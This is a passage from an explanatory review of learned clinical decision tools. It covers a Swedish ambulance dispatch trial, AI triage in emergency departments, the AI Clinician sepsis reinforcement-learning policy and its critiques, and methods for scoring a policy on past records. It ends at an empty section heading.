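The researchers used NEWS, a handwritten score, to judge whether the learned tool had helped. They counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or one tied for highest, based on the first vital signs recorded afterwards. They had trained the model on other outcomes, such as hospital admission, so this measure favoured neither the model nor the dispatchers.

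Dispatchers made the correct choice 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Picking a patient at random would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the dispatchers' lead over chance grew from about 7 points to about 13. The odds of a correct choice were 1.28 times as high with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.63 (p = 0.047). The researchers had expected a similar improvement based on past data, from 65.3% to 70.3%.

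This is encouraging but fragile evidence, for several reasons:

- **Early stop.** The researchers had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. That is less worrying than stopping because the result had just become significant, but it left the trial underpowered.
- **Uneven groups.** The analysis included 660 situations with the tool and 585 without, although each had the same chance of either. Dispatchers may have tried again when the software hid its recommendation. The researchers discarded 350 randomisations that broke the protocol, and 200 of those had first gone to the control group. Patients in the two groups were similar, so the researchers think bias is unlikely.
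- **Random seed.** Between 3.7% and 4.8% of the values for each vital sign were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with plausible values drawn partly at random. They report that changing the seed, the number that starts the random draws, can by itself make the main result significant or not significant.
- **Model updates.** The researchers retrained the model in December 2021, when its performance seemed to be slipping, and again in June 2024, when the second site joined. They changed only the data. The trial therefore tested a model with maintenance, and its result may not apply to a model that nobody updates.

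The secondary results are mostly consistent with the main one. At the first site, dispatchers chose the patient who scored highest on a combination of ambulance findings, treatment, admission and death more often with the tool (69.6%) than without it (63.0%). The average gap in NEWS between the chosen patient and the others was also larger with the tool, but not significantly. None of these results shows that patients did better because the ambulance reached them sooner.

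Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the model's recommendation and 54.0% when they couldn't, so seeing it changed their decisions. If they had always followed it, 72.2% of their choices would have been correct. This estimate is more reliable than most estimates of what an unused recommendation would have achieved, because the researchers had vital signs for nearly all the patients, regardless of who got the first ambulance. However, a patient's condition could have changed during a longer wait.

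The overrides therefore made decisions slightly worse on average, at least as measured by NEWS. Dispatchers also made little use of the confidence indicator. They followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the model's choice was correct 78.5% of the time when confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low.

The trial doesn't show that a learned tool can replace a handwritten protocol. Only patients whom the protocol had already helped place in the low-priority group could enter the trial. Of the learned model's 2,367 inputs, 861 were answers to the protocol's questions, so a dispatch centre that removed the protocol would also lose much of the data the model needs.

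### Emergency departments have few live tests

Patients who reach an emergency department go through triage again. Many departments use a handwritten scale such as the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which sorts patients into five levels by how urgent their condition is and how many resources they are likely to need.

Learned models usually beat handwritten triage scales on past records. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) combined four studies of adults and found an average AUROC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness. In each study, the model's AUROC was 0.065 to 0.120 higher than that of conventional triage. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (Bala, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger difference in a Korean study of 2.6 million visits by children, where a learned model had an AUROC of 0.991 and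 the handwritten scale had 0.844.

Evidence from live use is much scarcer, and has been for years. Miles, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine-learning risk prediction models to triage the acuity of undifferentiated patients*, examined 92 models from 25 studies, and only four models used any data collected prospectively. Bala and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2021 and April 2025 and included eight, none of which prospectively tested a tool in use. *Artificial Intelligence in emergency department triage*, by Souza, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), included 19 publications, none of them a randomised trial. The broadest review, published by Ashour and colleagues in October 2026, included 27 studies. Eight compared care with and without a tool but did not randomise, and the only randomised trial tested remote triage, not a learned model.

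Reviewers who define the field differently do find some prospective work. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care* lists a 2025 review by Yi and colleagues that looked only for prospective studies of AI triage and found seven, ranging from 146 to 17,072 patients. The listing classifies five as randomised trials, although neither Souza and colleagues nor Ashour and colleagues found any randomised trial of a learned triage model. A study can collect data prospectively without testing whether a tool changes care. The six studies in *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* include observational studies and system development, and some of the tools help staff with documentation.

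The most informative live study concerns TriageGO, a learned tool that recommends a triage level to the nurse, using five levels as the ESI does. The tool estimates a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the risk of critical care or emergency surgery is high, and otherwise uses the risk of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and makes the final decision.

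In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (2026), Levin, Steinhart and colleagues compare the 180 days before and after three US emergency departments each introduced an AI triage tool made by Levin's employer. The share of visits that nurses placed in the two least urgent levels rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, while the share in the middle level fell from 48.8% to 39.7%. The median visit became 19 minutes shorter. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers attribute about 16 of those minutes to the tool.

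These figures suggest that nurses changed their decisions and patients moved through the departments faster, but they don't show that the new levels were more accurate. Moving more patients into the less urgent levels saves time, but it would be dangerous if some of those patients were seriously ill. The study also had no comparison group, and Ashour and colleagues rated another multisite before-and-after study of AI triage at serious risk of bias because it also lacked one.

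One study reports better patient outcomes than under the ESI, but it is too inconsistent to rely on. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared the commercial tool Infermedica with the ESI and another handwritten scale in 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital. It reports shorter waits and fewer deaths with Infermedica. The paper describes the study as randomised in some places and observational in others. It bases its error rates on 300 reviewed cases per group, but its table gives error counts out of 6,000. The study also excluded patients with unstable vital signs, for whom a triage mistake matters most.

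Two other large comparisons show how well models agree with staff or predict outcomes, but not whether using the models improves care. Mount Sinai compared a model's predictions of hospital admission with those of more than 500 triage nurses over nearly 50,000 visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not significantly improve accuracy.

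In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) gave 39,375 past cases to seven general-purpose language models from 2025. The best agreement with the doctors' ESI levels was 0.467, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much stronger models have since replaced these. The measure also treats the doctors' decision as the right answer, so a model that triaged better than the doctors would score lower for disagreeing with them.

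### From a correct prediction to a better decision

A prediction model can help only when it is right, the person using it would otherwise have been wrong, and that person follows it. The dispatch trials are valuable because they measured all three, including *compliance*, which is how often staff do what the tool recommends.

| | Copenhagen | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without the tool | 90.5% | 62.5% |
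| Correct decisions with the tool | 93.1% | 68.3% |
| Correct decisions if staff had always followed it | 100% | 72.2% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 27% | 60% |

The Copenhagen figure is 100% because the analysis included only arrests that the model had flagged. The possible gain was just under 10 percentage points in both trials, but the Swedish dispatchers achieved more than twice as much of it as the Copenhagen dispatchers. Both shares are rough, since chance could account for much of the difference.

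Neither trial tested why compliance might differ, but the tasks suggest some reasons. In Sweden, dispatchers pressed a button to get the recommendation when they were deciding which patient to send an ambulance to. Following it required no extra ambulance, because one was going to one of the patients anyway. In Copenhagen, the alert appeared during a tense phone call without the dispatcher requesting it. It was usually false, and following it meant committing more vehicles. Sepsis alerts in hospitals are more like the Copenhagen alerts.

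The trials show that a model's accuracy can carry over from old records to live use, but the benefit still depends on who acts on the output. A policy that acts without a human would remove the problem of staff not following the model. In Sweden, automatic dispatch might have raised correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. The Swedish trial also gives some reason to doubt that a human veto always makes a system safer, since the vetoes lowered measured accuracy. But NEWS may not capture everything dispatchers and nurses consider when they overrule the model.

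Automation would also remove work that people did around the model's decision. The Swedish dispatchers left out of the trial any situation where the patients' locations mattered, someone was lying outdoors in the cold, or healthcare staff were already with a patient. A policy acting alone would have to recognise those situations, and the trial provides no evidence that it could. In Copenhagen, dispatchers kept answering calls while the software was down. They also handled the calls in which the model raised no alert, which included 15% of the arrests. Those calls were not in the trial, so it can't show how many arrests a policy would miss if it replaced the dispatchers.

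An automatic policy would also send an ambulance for every false alert, whereas a dispatcher who ignores one loses only a moment's attention. The 2.7% increase in Copenhagen might be manageable, but that figure depends on the alert threshold used in the trial and the mix of calls at the time. If a change in the calls doubled the number of false alerts, the policy would send twice as many ambulances in response to them, because no dispatcher would be there to ignore the alerts.

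## Did reinforcement learning find better sepsis treatment than doctors give?

Nobody knows yet. In 2018, researchers from Imperial College London, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Philips Healthcare published the AI Clinician, a policy trained with offline RL to dose two sepsis treatments. They estimated from past records that it would do better than the doctors who had made the original decisions. That evidence has several known faults, and no published trial appears to have measured whether patients do better when doctors follow the policy.

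### From patient records to a table of doses

The AI Clinician recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for adults with sepsis in intensive care. Too much or too little of either can harm the patient, and doctors vary widely in how they combine them.

The developers started with 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital. They built the policy in six steps:

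1. They extracted 48 variables for each patient, such as age, vital signs and blood tests, and cut each record into four-hour blocks. If a block held several readings of the same variable, they averaged them or added them up.
2. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones. Each group is a state.
3. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, the lowest being none, which gives 25 possible combinations. Each combination is an action.
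4. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next block. They dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times.
5. They set the reward at +100 for a patient who was alive 90 days after admission and −100 for one who had died. Nothing else earned a reward, and each block of delay reduced the reward's value by 1%.
6. They ran an algorithm that found the action with the highest expected reward in every state.

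Suppose the 70-year-old man with the chest infection is now in intensive care, and his condition over the last four hours puts him in state 212. In the records, 60% of the patients who got a low dose of vasopressor in that state moved to a state worth 80 points, and 40% moved to one worth 20. The low dose is worth 0.99 × (0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20), or about 55 points. If the patients who got only fluid split evenly between the same two states, fluid is worth about 50 points, so the policy recommends the low dose of vasopressor.

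The value of each state depends on what the policy does next, so the algorithm works in rounds. It starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The result is a lookup table with one pair of doses for each state.

This calculation treats all the patients in a state as interchangeable, so differences between them that the record doesn't capture can cause confounding.

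The training data are also sparse, with roughly 200,000 decisions across 18,750 combinations of state and action, or about ten per combination on average. The developers therefore restricted the policy to actions that doctors had taken fairly often. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reports that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the policy recommends an action that doctors rarely took.

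Clustering depends partly on chance, so the developers repeated the process 500 times with different random selections of 80% of the records. They scored each version on the remaining 20% and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound, which is a cautious estimate of its value. They then tested that version on a second database of 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units. That database didn't record survival at 90 days, so they used survival in hospital instead.

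### The claim and what it left out

On the second database, the AI Clinician's estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. Scores range from about −100, if every patient died, to about 100, if every patient survived. If we ignore the discount for delay, these scores correspond to a mortality of about 8% for the AI Clinician and 22% for the doctors. The conversion is rough, since 16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital, rather than 22%.

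*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to an interface built on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that such models could reduce mortality from around 13% to around 5%. The AI Clinician's developers claimed only that their policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' and could improve outcomes, and they said it would need prospective trials. A reduction as large as the cited estimate would be extraordinary, since by the developers' own account 10 to 15 years of attempts to reduce sepsis deaths with new treatments had all failed, and this is a reason to check the method before believing the result.

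The study compared the AI Clinician with doctors, a policy that picked doses at random, and one that never gave either treatment, but not with a handwritten rule. The doctors in the records had guidelines to draw on, but the study didn't separate the decisions that followed them from those that didn't. It therefore can't show whether the AI Clinician would beat a good protocol that staff followed consistently.

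The policy differed from doctors mainly in recommending less fluid and more use of vasopressors. It would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which giving a vasopressor earlier brought shock under control more often. That result supports the general direction of the policy's advice, but hospitals could also write a simple rule, "start vasopressors earlier", into a protocol. The trial didn't test whether 750 separate recommendations would add any benefit beyond that rule.

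As a second piece of evidence, the developers reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones. Confounding could produce this pattern too. A patient who keeps getting worse may need far more vasopressor than the policy suggests for his state, and he is also more likely to die. Another problem is that the developers averaged the gap between actual and recommended doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who got a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this and write that adding up the absolute differences gives a different picture.

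The original study has two more faults. The records date laboratory results from when staff took the sample, so the policy could use some results that doctors hadn't yet received. The AI Clinician's advantage also depended on how the developers modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they kept the policy fixed and tried 500 models of that behaviour, the AI Clinician's lower confidence bound was above the doctors' upper bound in 66.4% of the runs. In the other third, the two ranges overlapped or the doctors' range was higher.

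### When giving no drugs scores better than doctors

In the best-known critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that in most of the developers' own 500 runs, the policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. Taken literally, this means patients with sepsis would do better if intensive care units stopped treating their blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model or with how the developers had scored it.

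Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method counts only patients whose doctors acted as the policy would. For a policy of giving no drugs, they argued, those are the healthiest patients, so its score can't be compared with the others. They added that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, whereas a strong bias would have led it to recommend mostly no treatment.

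The first half of the reply is convincing, but it includes the concession that the method can give a bad policy a high score because of which patients it counts. The second half is weaker because the developers trained each version on the transition counts and used the scoring method only afterwards, to choose among the 500 versions and compare the winner with doctors. A bias in the score would therefore not have led the policy to learn to withhold drugs, so the fact that it doesn't withhold them can't show that its score is unbiased. Its score could still come mainly from patients who were likely to survive anyway.

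Training on the transition counts gave the policy no incentive to keep very sick patients out of its evaluation. This counts against Jeter and colleagues' suggestion that it learned to avoid treating them for that reason. However, choosing among 500 finished versions might have favoured one that happened to behave that way.

Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system, since the developers had not yet released their code. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours when his mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg, even though the policy overall scored well above the doctors. But it used one-hour blocks instead of the original four-hour ones, and its 5,366 patients had all received both fluid and vasopressors, so they were much sicker (40% died). The developers objected that this was not their model, and that leaving out patients who didn't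 receive both treatments removes one of the hardest decisions, when to start. They also noted that the patient's own doctors had let his pressure stay around 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little change in vasopressor dose, which suggests something unusual was going on.

The reconstruction shows that this general method can produce a policy that scores high but gives alarming advice. It doesn't show that the AI Clinician gives such advice, and one patient is too few to tell how often the rebuilt version did.

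On other points, each side had some success:

- Jeter and colleagues calculated that 83.5% of the patients in the second database would have had sepsis, which they called absurd. The developers answered that this left out more than 900,000 patients without signs of infection, and that including them brings the rate to about 10%.
- Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the transition counts describe real patients. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is a good match, but it tests the model only on what doctors already did. It can't show that the model predicts correctly what would happen under different treatment.
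- Jeter and colleagues criticised the reward for ignoring blood pressure. The developers replied that treatments which improve such short-term measures have sometimes worsened survival in trials, which is a good reason to reward survival.
- Jeter and colleagues argued that blood pressure can collapse and recover within four hours, so a block might show a drug going to a patient with normal pressure. The developers agreed that four hours is "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the data available.

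The developers also accepted that their first model might have learned some wrong decisions. They called it a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Both sides therefore agreed that nobody should use it on patients without further testing, though they disagreed about how much to trust the estimate until then.

### Checking the policy against handwritten limits

Members of the same team later tested the AI Clinician itself for the kind of behaviour that worried Jeter and colleagues. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazardous choices. They then counted how often doctors had made these choices in the MIMIC-III records and how often the policy would have.

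| Situation | Hazardous choice | Times the situation arose | Doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 54% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 3% |
| Very low blood pressure and low pressure in the veins near the heart | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

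The policy made fewer hazardous choices than doctors in three of the situations. In the third row, the difference was not statistically significant. This is better evidence than the reconstruction because it covers the real policy and many patients. But the overall improvement was small. Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, and the AI Clinician would have made one at 20,079, just under 7% fewer.

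Some of the doctors' choices may not have been mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill in other ways, and they suggest that the doctors may have decided to tolerate it. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure in sepsis.

Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous choice. The number of these choices fell to 18,929, or 12% below the doctors' figure. A penalty lowers the expected reward of a hazardous choice, but the policy still makes that choice if the expected reward remains high enough. A handwritten rule that blocked these choices would have reduced the number to zero, but it would also have overruled the policy in cases where the choice was justified. Developers can use written safety limits in a policy's training or as a fixed boundary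 on its choices, and the two methods give different guarantees.

The same study shows how unstable the policy's estimated value is. The original AI Clinician scored 99.5 and the doctors scored 0. The gap had grown from about 28 points to almost 100, even though the study used records from the database that supplied the training data. Whatever caused the change, these scores can't be read as survival rates. If the scale was the same as in 2018, a score of 0 would mean that about half of the patients died, but 90-day mortality in the original MIMIC-III group was 19%.

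### Studies with doctors

Imperial College London planned a series of live studies. In the first, *AI Clinician XP1*, researchers showed off-duty intensive care doctors batches of patient data with names removed. The doctors could judge the policy's advice, but nobody used it to treat a patient, so the study was close to silent running. The researchers wanted to connect the software to electronic records and check its safety on current British patients.

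The second study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, would put the system on bedside computers in four London intensive care units, with a target of 64 participants. Doctors would say whether they agreed with each dose the system suggested, whether it changed their prescription, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers would also log crashes and missing data. The study is observational, and its stated purpose is to prepare for a large randomised trial of patient outcomes.

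The team does not appear to have published results from either study. The second study's registry entry was last updated in February 2023, four months before the planned completion date, and Imperial College London had not by then indicated that recruitment had begun. The registry now lists the study's status as unknown. There is also no sign of the randomised trial.

Researchers have also studied how doctors react to this kind of advice, using a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each assessed six simulated patients, using a mannequin, a monitor and charts. For each patient, they prescribed doses, saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, and could then change their prescription. The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves, and two were unsafe.

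The researchers asked doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it. The doctors said yes for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either said yes or asked for a senior opinion for 92% of the unsafe recommendations. But two of the 38 doctors changed their minds and accepted an unsafe dose after a researcher playing the nurse argued for it. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and doctors might miss subtler mistakes more often. The experiment tested how well doctors catch unsafe recommendations, so it provides no evidence about the AI Clinician's own advice.

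Other studies have been further removed from patient care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used written scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's suggestions affect the doses doctors prescribe. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine clinicians and nurses at three London hospitals. Such studies can help researchers design a trial but can't replace one.

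### Newer policies, still scored on old records

The most informative recent study, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), tested a different treatment model both on patient records and with doctors. The model finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans and recommends the plan with the lowest risk. On the records of 6,928 patients not used in training, the model's recommendations had a significantly higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions.

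That advantage disappeared in complex cases. The model's estimated value was below the doctors' among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems and among those whose reasonable treatment options differed widely. The estimates for these groups are too imprecise to show that the model was worse than doctors, but it did significantly worse relative to doctors in these groups than in other patients. The average over all patients had hidden this drop in the cases where doctors most need help.

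Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical care physicians. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice shown | Choices the experts rated optimal | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
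| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better or worse choices than no advice. The physicians who saw one recommended treatment did best, even though the recommendation was usually not optimal. When it was poor, they often chose a slightly different dose, and these choices were much more often optimal than those further from the recommendation. Some physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case.

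In this experiment, people who overruled the tool made decisions much better, whereas in the Swedish dispatch trial they made them slightly worse on average. A policy that gave the recommended dose automatically would have made the optimal choice in fewer than a third of these cases, despite having beaten doctors on past records. However, the experiment used experts' ratings in place of patient outcomes, so a treatment that was better than experts believe would count as a mistake.

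Developers are also moving to language models. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes eight doses that resemble what doctors would give, and a second model picks among them, mainly by predicted long-term outcome. A language model then writes a justification, which can't affect the choice. The system uses the same four-hour blocks and 25 actions as the AI Clinician, and Pei and colleagues developed it on the same database, whose records date from 2001 to 2012.

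They scored it on 500 patients kept out of training. On a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival, its estimated value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken at face value, that would mean about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a group where only about 15 per 100 died. The language model was small. A stronger one might well propose better doses, but scoring it on the same records couldn't confirm that patients would benefit.

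This reliance on past data is normal in the field. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline RL in healthcare published between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 45 evaluated their policies only on past data, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a prospective trial in people, the step that the AI Clinician's developers said in 2018 was necessary. The three trials concerned type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, and none involved sepsis. The review doesn't cover the whole field, since *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a broader survey of RL in healthcare, included 246 articles.

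## How is a policy scored on decisions it did not make?

The two basic methods are to reweight the recorded patients so that those whose treatment fits the new policy count for more, and to train a model to predict what the policy would have achieved. Both work best when the policy stays close to what doctors did. If a policy makes many decisions in a row and often departs from the recorded treatments, its score can depend on a few patients, and standard methods can disagree about whether it beats the doctors.

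### Importance sampling

Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 20% of the patients in the same state as the 70-year-old man and treat the other 80% with fluid alone. A new policy would give every patient in that state the vasopressor. The records contain 100 such patients. By chance, 25 of them got the vasopressor instead of the expected 20. Of those 25, 20 survived.

*Importance sampling* weights each patient by the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded treatment, divided by the probability that doctors would. Patients who got the vasopressor have a weight of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5, so each represents five patients under the new policy. Patients who got only fluid have a weight of 0 ÷ 0.8 = 0, so they drop out of the estimate.

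For a chain of T decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) ÷ μ(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) ÷ μ(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(aₜ|sₜ) ÷ μ(aₜ|sₜ)], where the last step t is T

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, and μ(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. If R is a patient's total reward and there are n patients, the two common estimates of the new policy's value are:

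Importance sampling: (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) ÷ n

Weighted importance sampling: (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

In the example, let R be 1 for survival and 0 for death. Plain importance sampling gives 5 × 20 ÷ 100, or 100% survival, although five of the 25 patients who got the vasopressor died. If 30 patients had received it and 24 had survived, the estimate would have been 120%. The plain estimate is right on average over many datasets but can be far off in any one. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights, 125, and gives 80%, which is the survival rate among the patients who got the drug. This estimate always stays within the range of the recorded rewards, but it is slightly biased in small samples.

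Real data can produce much worse estimates than 120%. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) scored a sepsis policy on a scale from −100 to 100, and the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. Researchers therefore usually prefer the weighted version, which Sivaraman and colleagues used to compare their treatment model with doctors.

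Both versions assume the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. Doctors don't write these down, so the analyst has to estimate them with another model. The state must also include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, or the estimate will be confounded.

### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a policy recommends one action in each state, and doctors choose that action 70% of the time at each of ten steps. About 2.8% of the histories (0.7¹⁰) will match the policy throughout. In a cohort of 3,855 patients, that is about 109 people, each with a weight of about 35. The other 3,746 have a weight of zero, including those whose doctors departed from the policy only once.

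Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, on average only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. In the ten-step example, lowering the agreement per step from 70% to 60% would leave a similar number, 23 out of 3,855. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action in each state matched only 167 patients.

The patients who match also tend to have shorter stays. With 70% agreement per step, a patient with three decisions has a 34% chance of matching, and a patient with thirteen has a 1% chance. In the sepsis data, matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with 13 for the whole cohort. A long history that does match gets a large enough weight, in theory, to make up for its rarity. But the data may not include any long matching histories, and then the score contains no information about patients who need days of treatment.

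Counting the patients with non-zero weights gives only an upper limit on the effective sample size, because some weights may be much larger than others. The usual formula accounts for this:

Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If all 109 matching patients have the same weight, the effective sample size is 109. Now suppose doctors had only a 30% chance of choosing the recommended action at five of one patient's ten steps. That patient's weight rises from 35 to about 2,450, which is 39% of the total weight, and the effective sample size falls to about 6.

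Pei and colleagues scored a language-model policy on 500 patients, but the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. Their 95% confidence interval still excluded zero. They computed the interval by repeatedly resampling the same 500 patients, which can't show what would have happened with kinds of patients missing from the sample.

Even a large database can have a small effective sample size. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of drug treatment after stroke, had three-month outcomes for 44,894 patients but an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21% of the cohort. The researchers therefore ruled out importance sampling.

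One remedy is to cap the ratios so that no patient dominates the score, though this adds some bias. Pei and colleagues capped each ratio at 20, and the limits applied to 47% of them. Another remedy is to score a policy that is closer to current practice. In their guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues conclude that learning from records will be most reliable for refining what doctors already do, rather than for discovering new treatments.

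Pei and colleagues tried this second remedy on 571 patients at a Beijing hospital. They blended their policy with a model of the doctors' behaviour until no ratio exceeded 20 and the effective sample size was at least 10% of the patients used for the check. The blended policy's estimated advantage over doctors was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.043 to 0.172), compared with 0.214 for the unblended policy on the American data. A policy that stays close to the doctors' usually can't improve on it as much, but the blending may not explain the whole drop, because the patients and the available actions also differed.

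### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) avoids weights by training a model to predict outcomes. The model estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect if a patient in state s gets action a and the new policy makes every decision after that. The analyst fits it in four steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary guess for Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, compute a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. To value the next state, use the current Q and the action that the new policy would take there.
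3. Refit the model to predict these targets from the state and the recorded action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions stop changing, then average the predicted values over the patients' first states.

Suppose the 70-year-old man got fluid at noon and was in a new state at four o'clock. The new policy would give a vasopressor in that state, and the model's current estimate of that choice's value is 0.80. With a discount of 1% per block, the target for fluid at noon is 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. The target doesn't depend on what the man's doctor actually did at four. In each round, information about the final outcome moves one step further back in the history.

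FQE can therefore learn from every recorded step, including those of patients whose doctors later acted differently from the policy. This makes its estimates far less variable than those from importance sampling. But it assumes that the state contains everything relevant and that the model can represent the true values. If the policy chooses an action that doctors rarely took in the same state, the model has to extrapolate from other patients.

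Gottesman and colleagues trained sepsis policies using predicted values, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm had almost no examples of minimal treatment in such patients, so it extrapolated and rated that option above aggressive treatment, which had known bad results. An FQE model could make the same mistake and give such a policy a high score.

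FQE can give a narrow confidence interval even when its estimate is wrong. Pei and colleagues used FQE to score a policy that picked doses at random and got 0.395, with an interval from 0.379 to 0.411. The interval accounts for chance in which patients were sampled, but not for how wrong the model might be about doses those patients never got.

Some researchers skip FQE and score a policy using the values the algorithm learned during training. This is riskier because the policy picks the actions with the highest predicted values, which tend to be overestimates. Across about 450 runs in the stroke study, these scores were 5 to 131 times as high as the FQE scores.

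Simulating patients with a model built from the training data can also overestimate a policy's performance. When Gottesman and colleagues did this, the learned policy scored about 70, even though a score of about 50 would have meant that no patient died.

### Doubly robust estimation

*Doubly robust estimation* starts with the model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of:

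(predicted reward under the new policy) + w × (actual reward − predicted reward for the recorded action)

If the model predicts that 70% of the 100 patients in the earlier example would survive on the vasopressor, it expects 17.5 survivors among the 25 who got it. In fact, 20 survived. Multiplying the surplus of 2.5 by its weight of 5 gives 12.5, which adds 12.5 percentage points when spread over the 100 patients.

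| Method | Calculation | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 5 × 20 ÷ 100 | 100% |
| Weighted importance sampling | 5 × 20 ÷ 125 | 80% |
| Model prediction alone | – | 70% |
| Doubly robust | 70% + 5 × 2.5 ÷ 100 | 82.5% |
| Weighted doubly robust | 70% + 5 × 2.5 ÷ 125 | 80% |

The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the model of the doctors' behaviour is right. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too. With a long chain of decisions, the correction can depend on as few patients as importance sampling does.

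Gottesman and colleagues found that a weighted doubly robust estimate was also too optimistic because its outcome model was. The estimate made their learned policy look better than the doctors, but the advantage disappeared under a form of weighted importance sampling that used no outcome model.

The correction can also push a score outside the possible range. On Pei and colleagues' scale from −1 to +1, the random policy's doubly robust score was −1.498. An early version of their policy scored 1.022, above the +1 it would get for saving every patient.

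### Actions that nobody took

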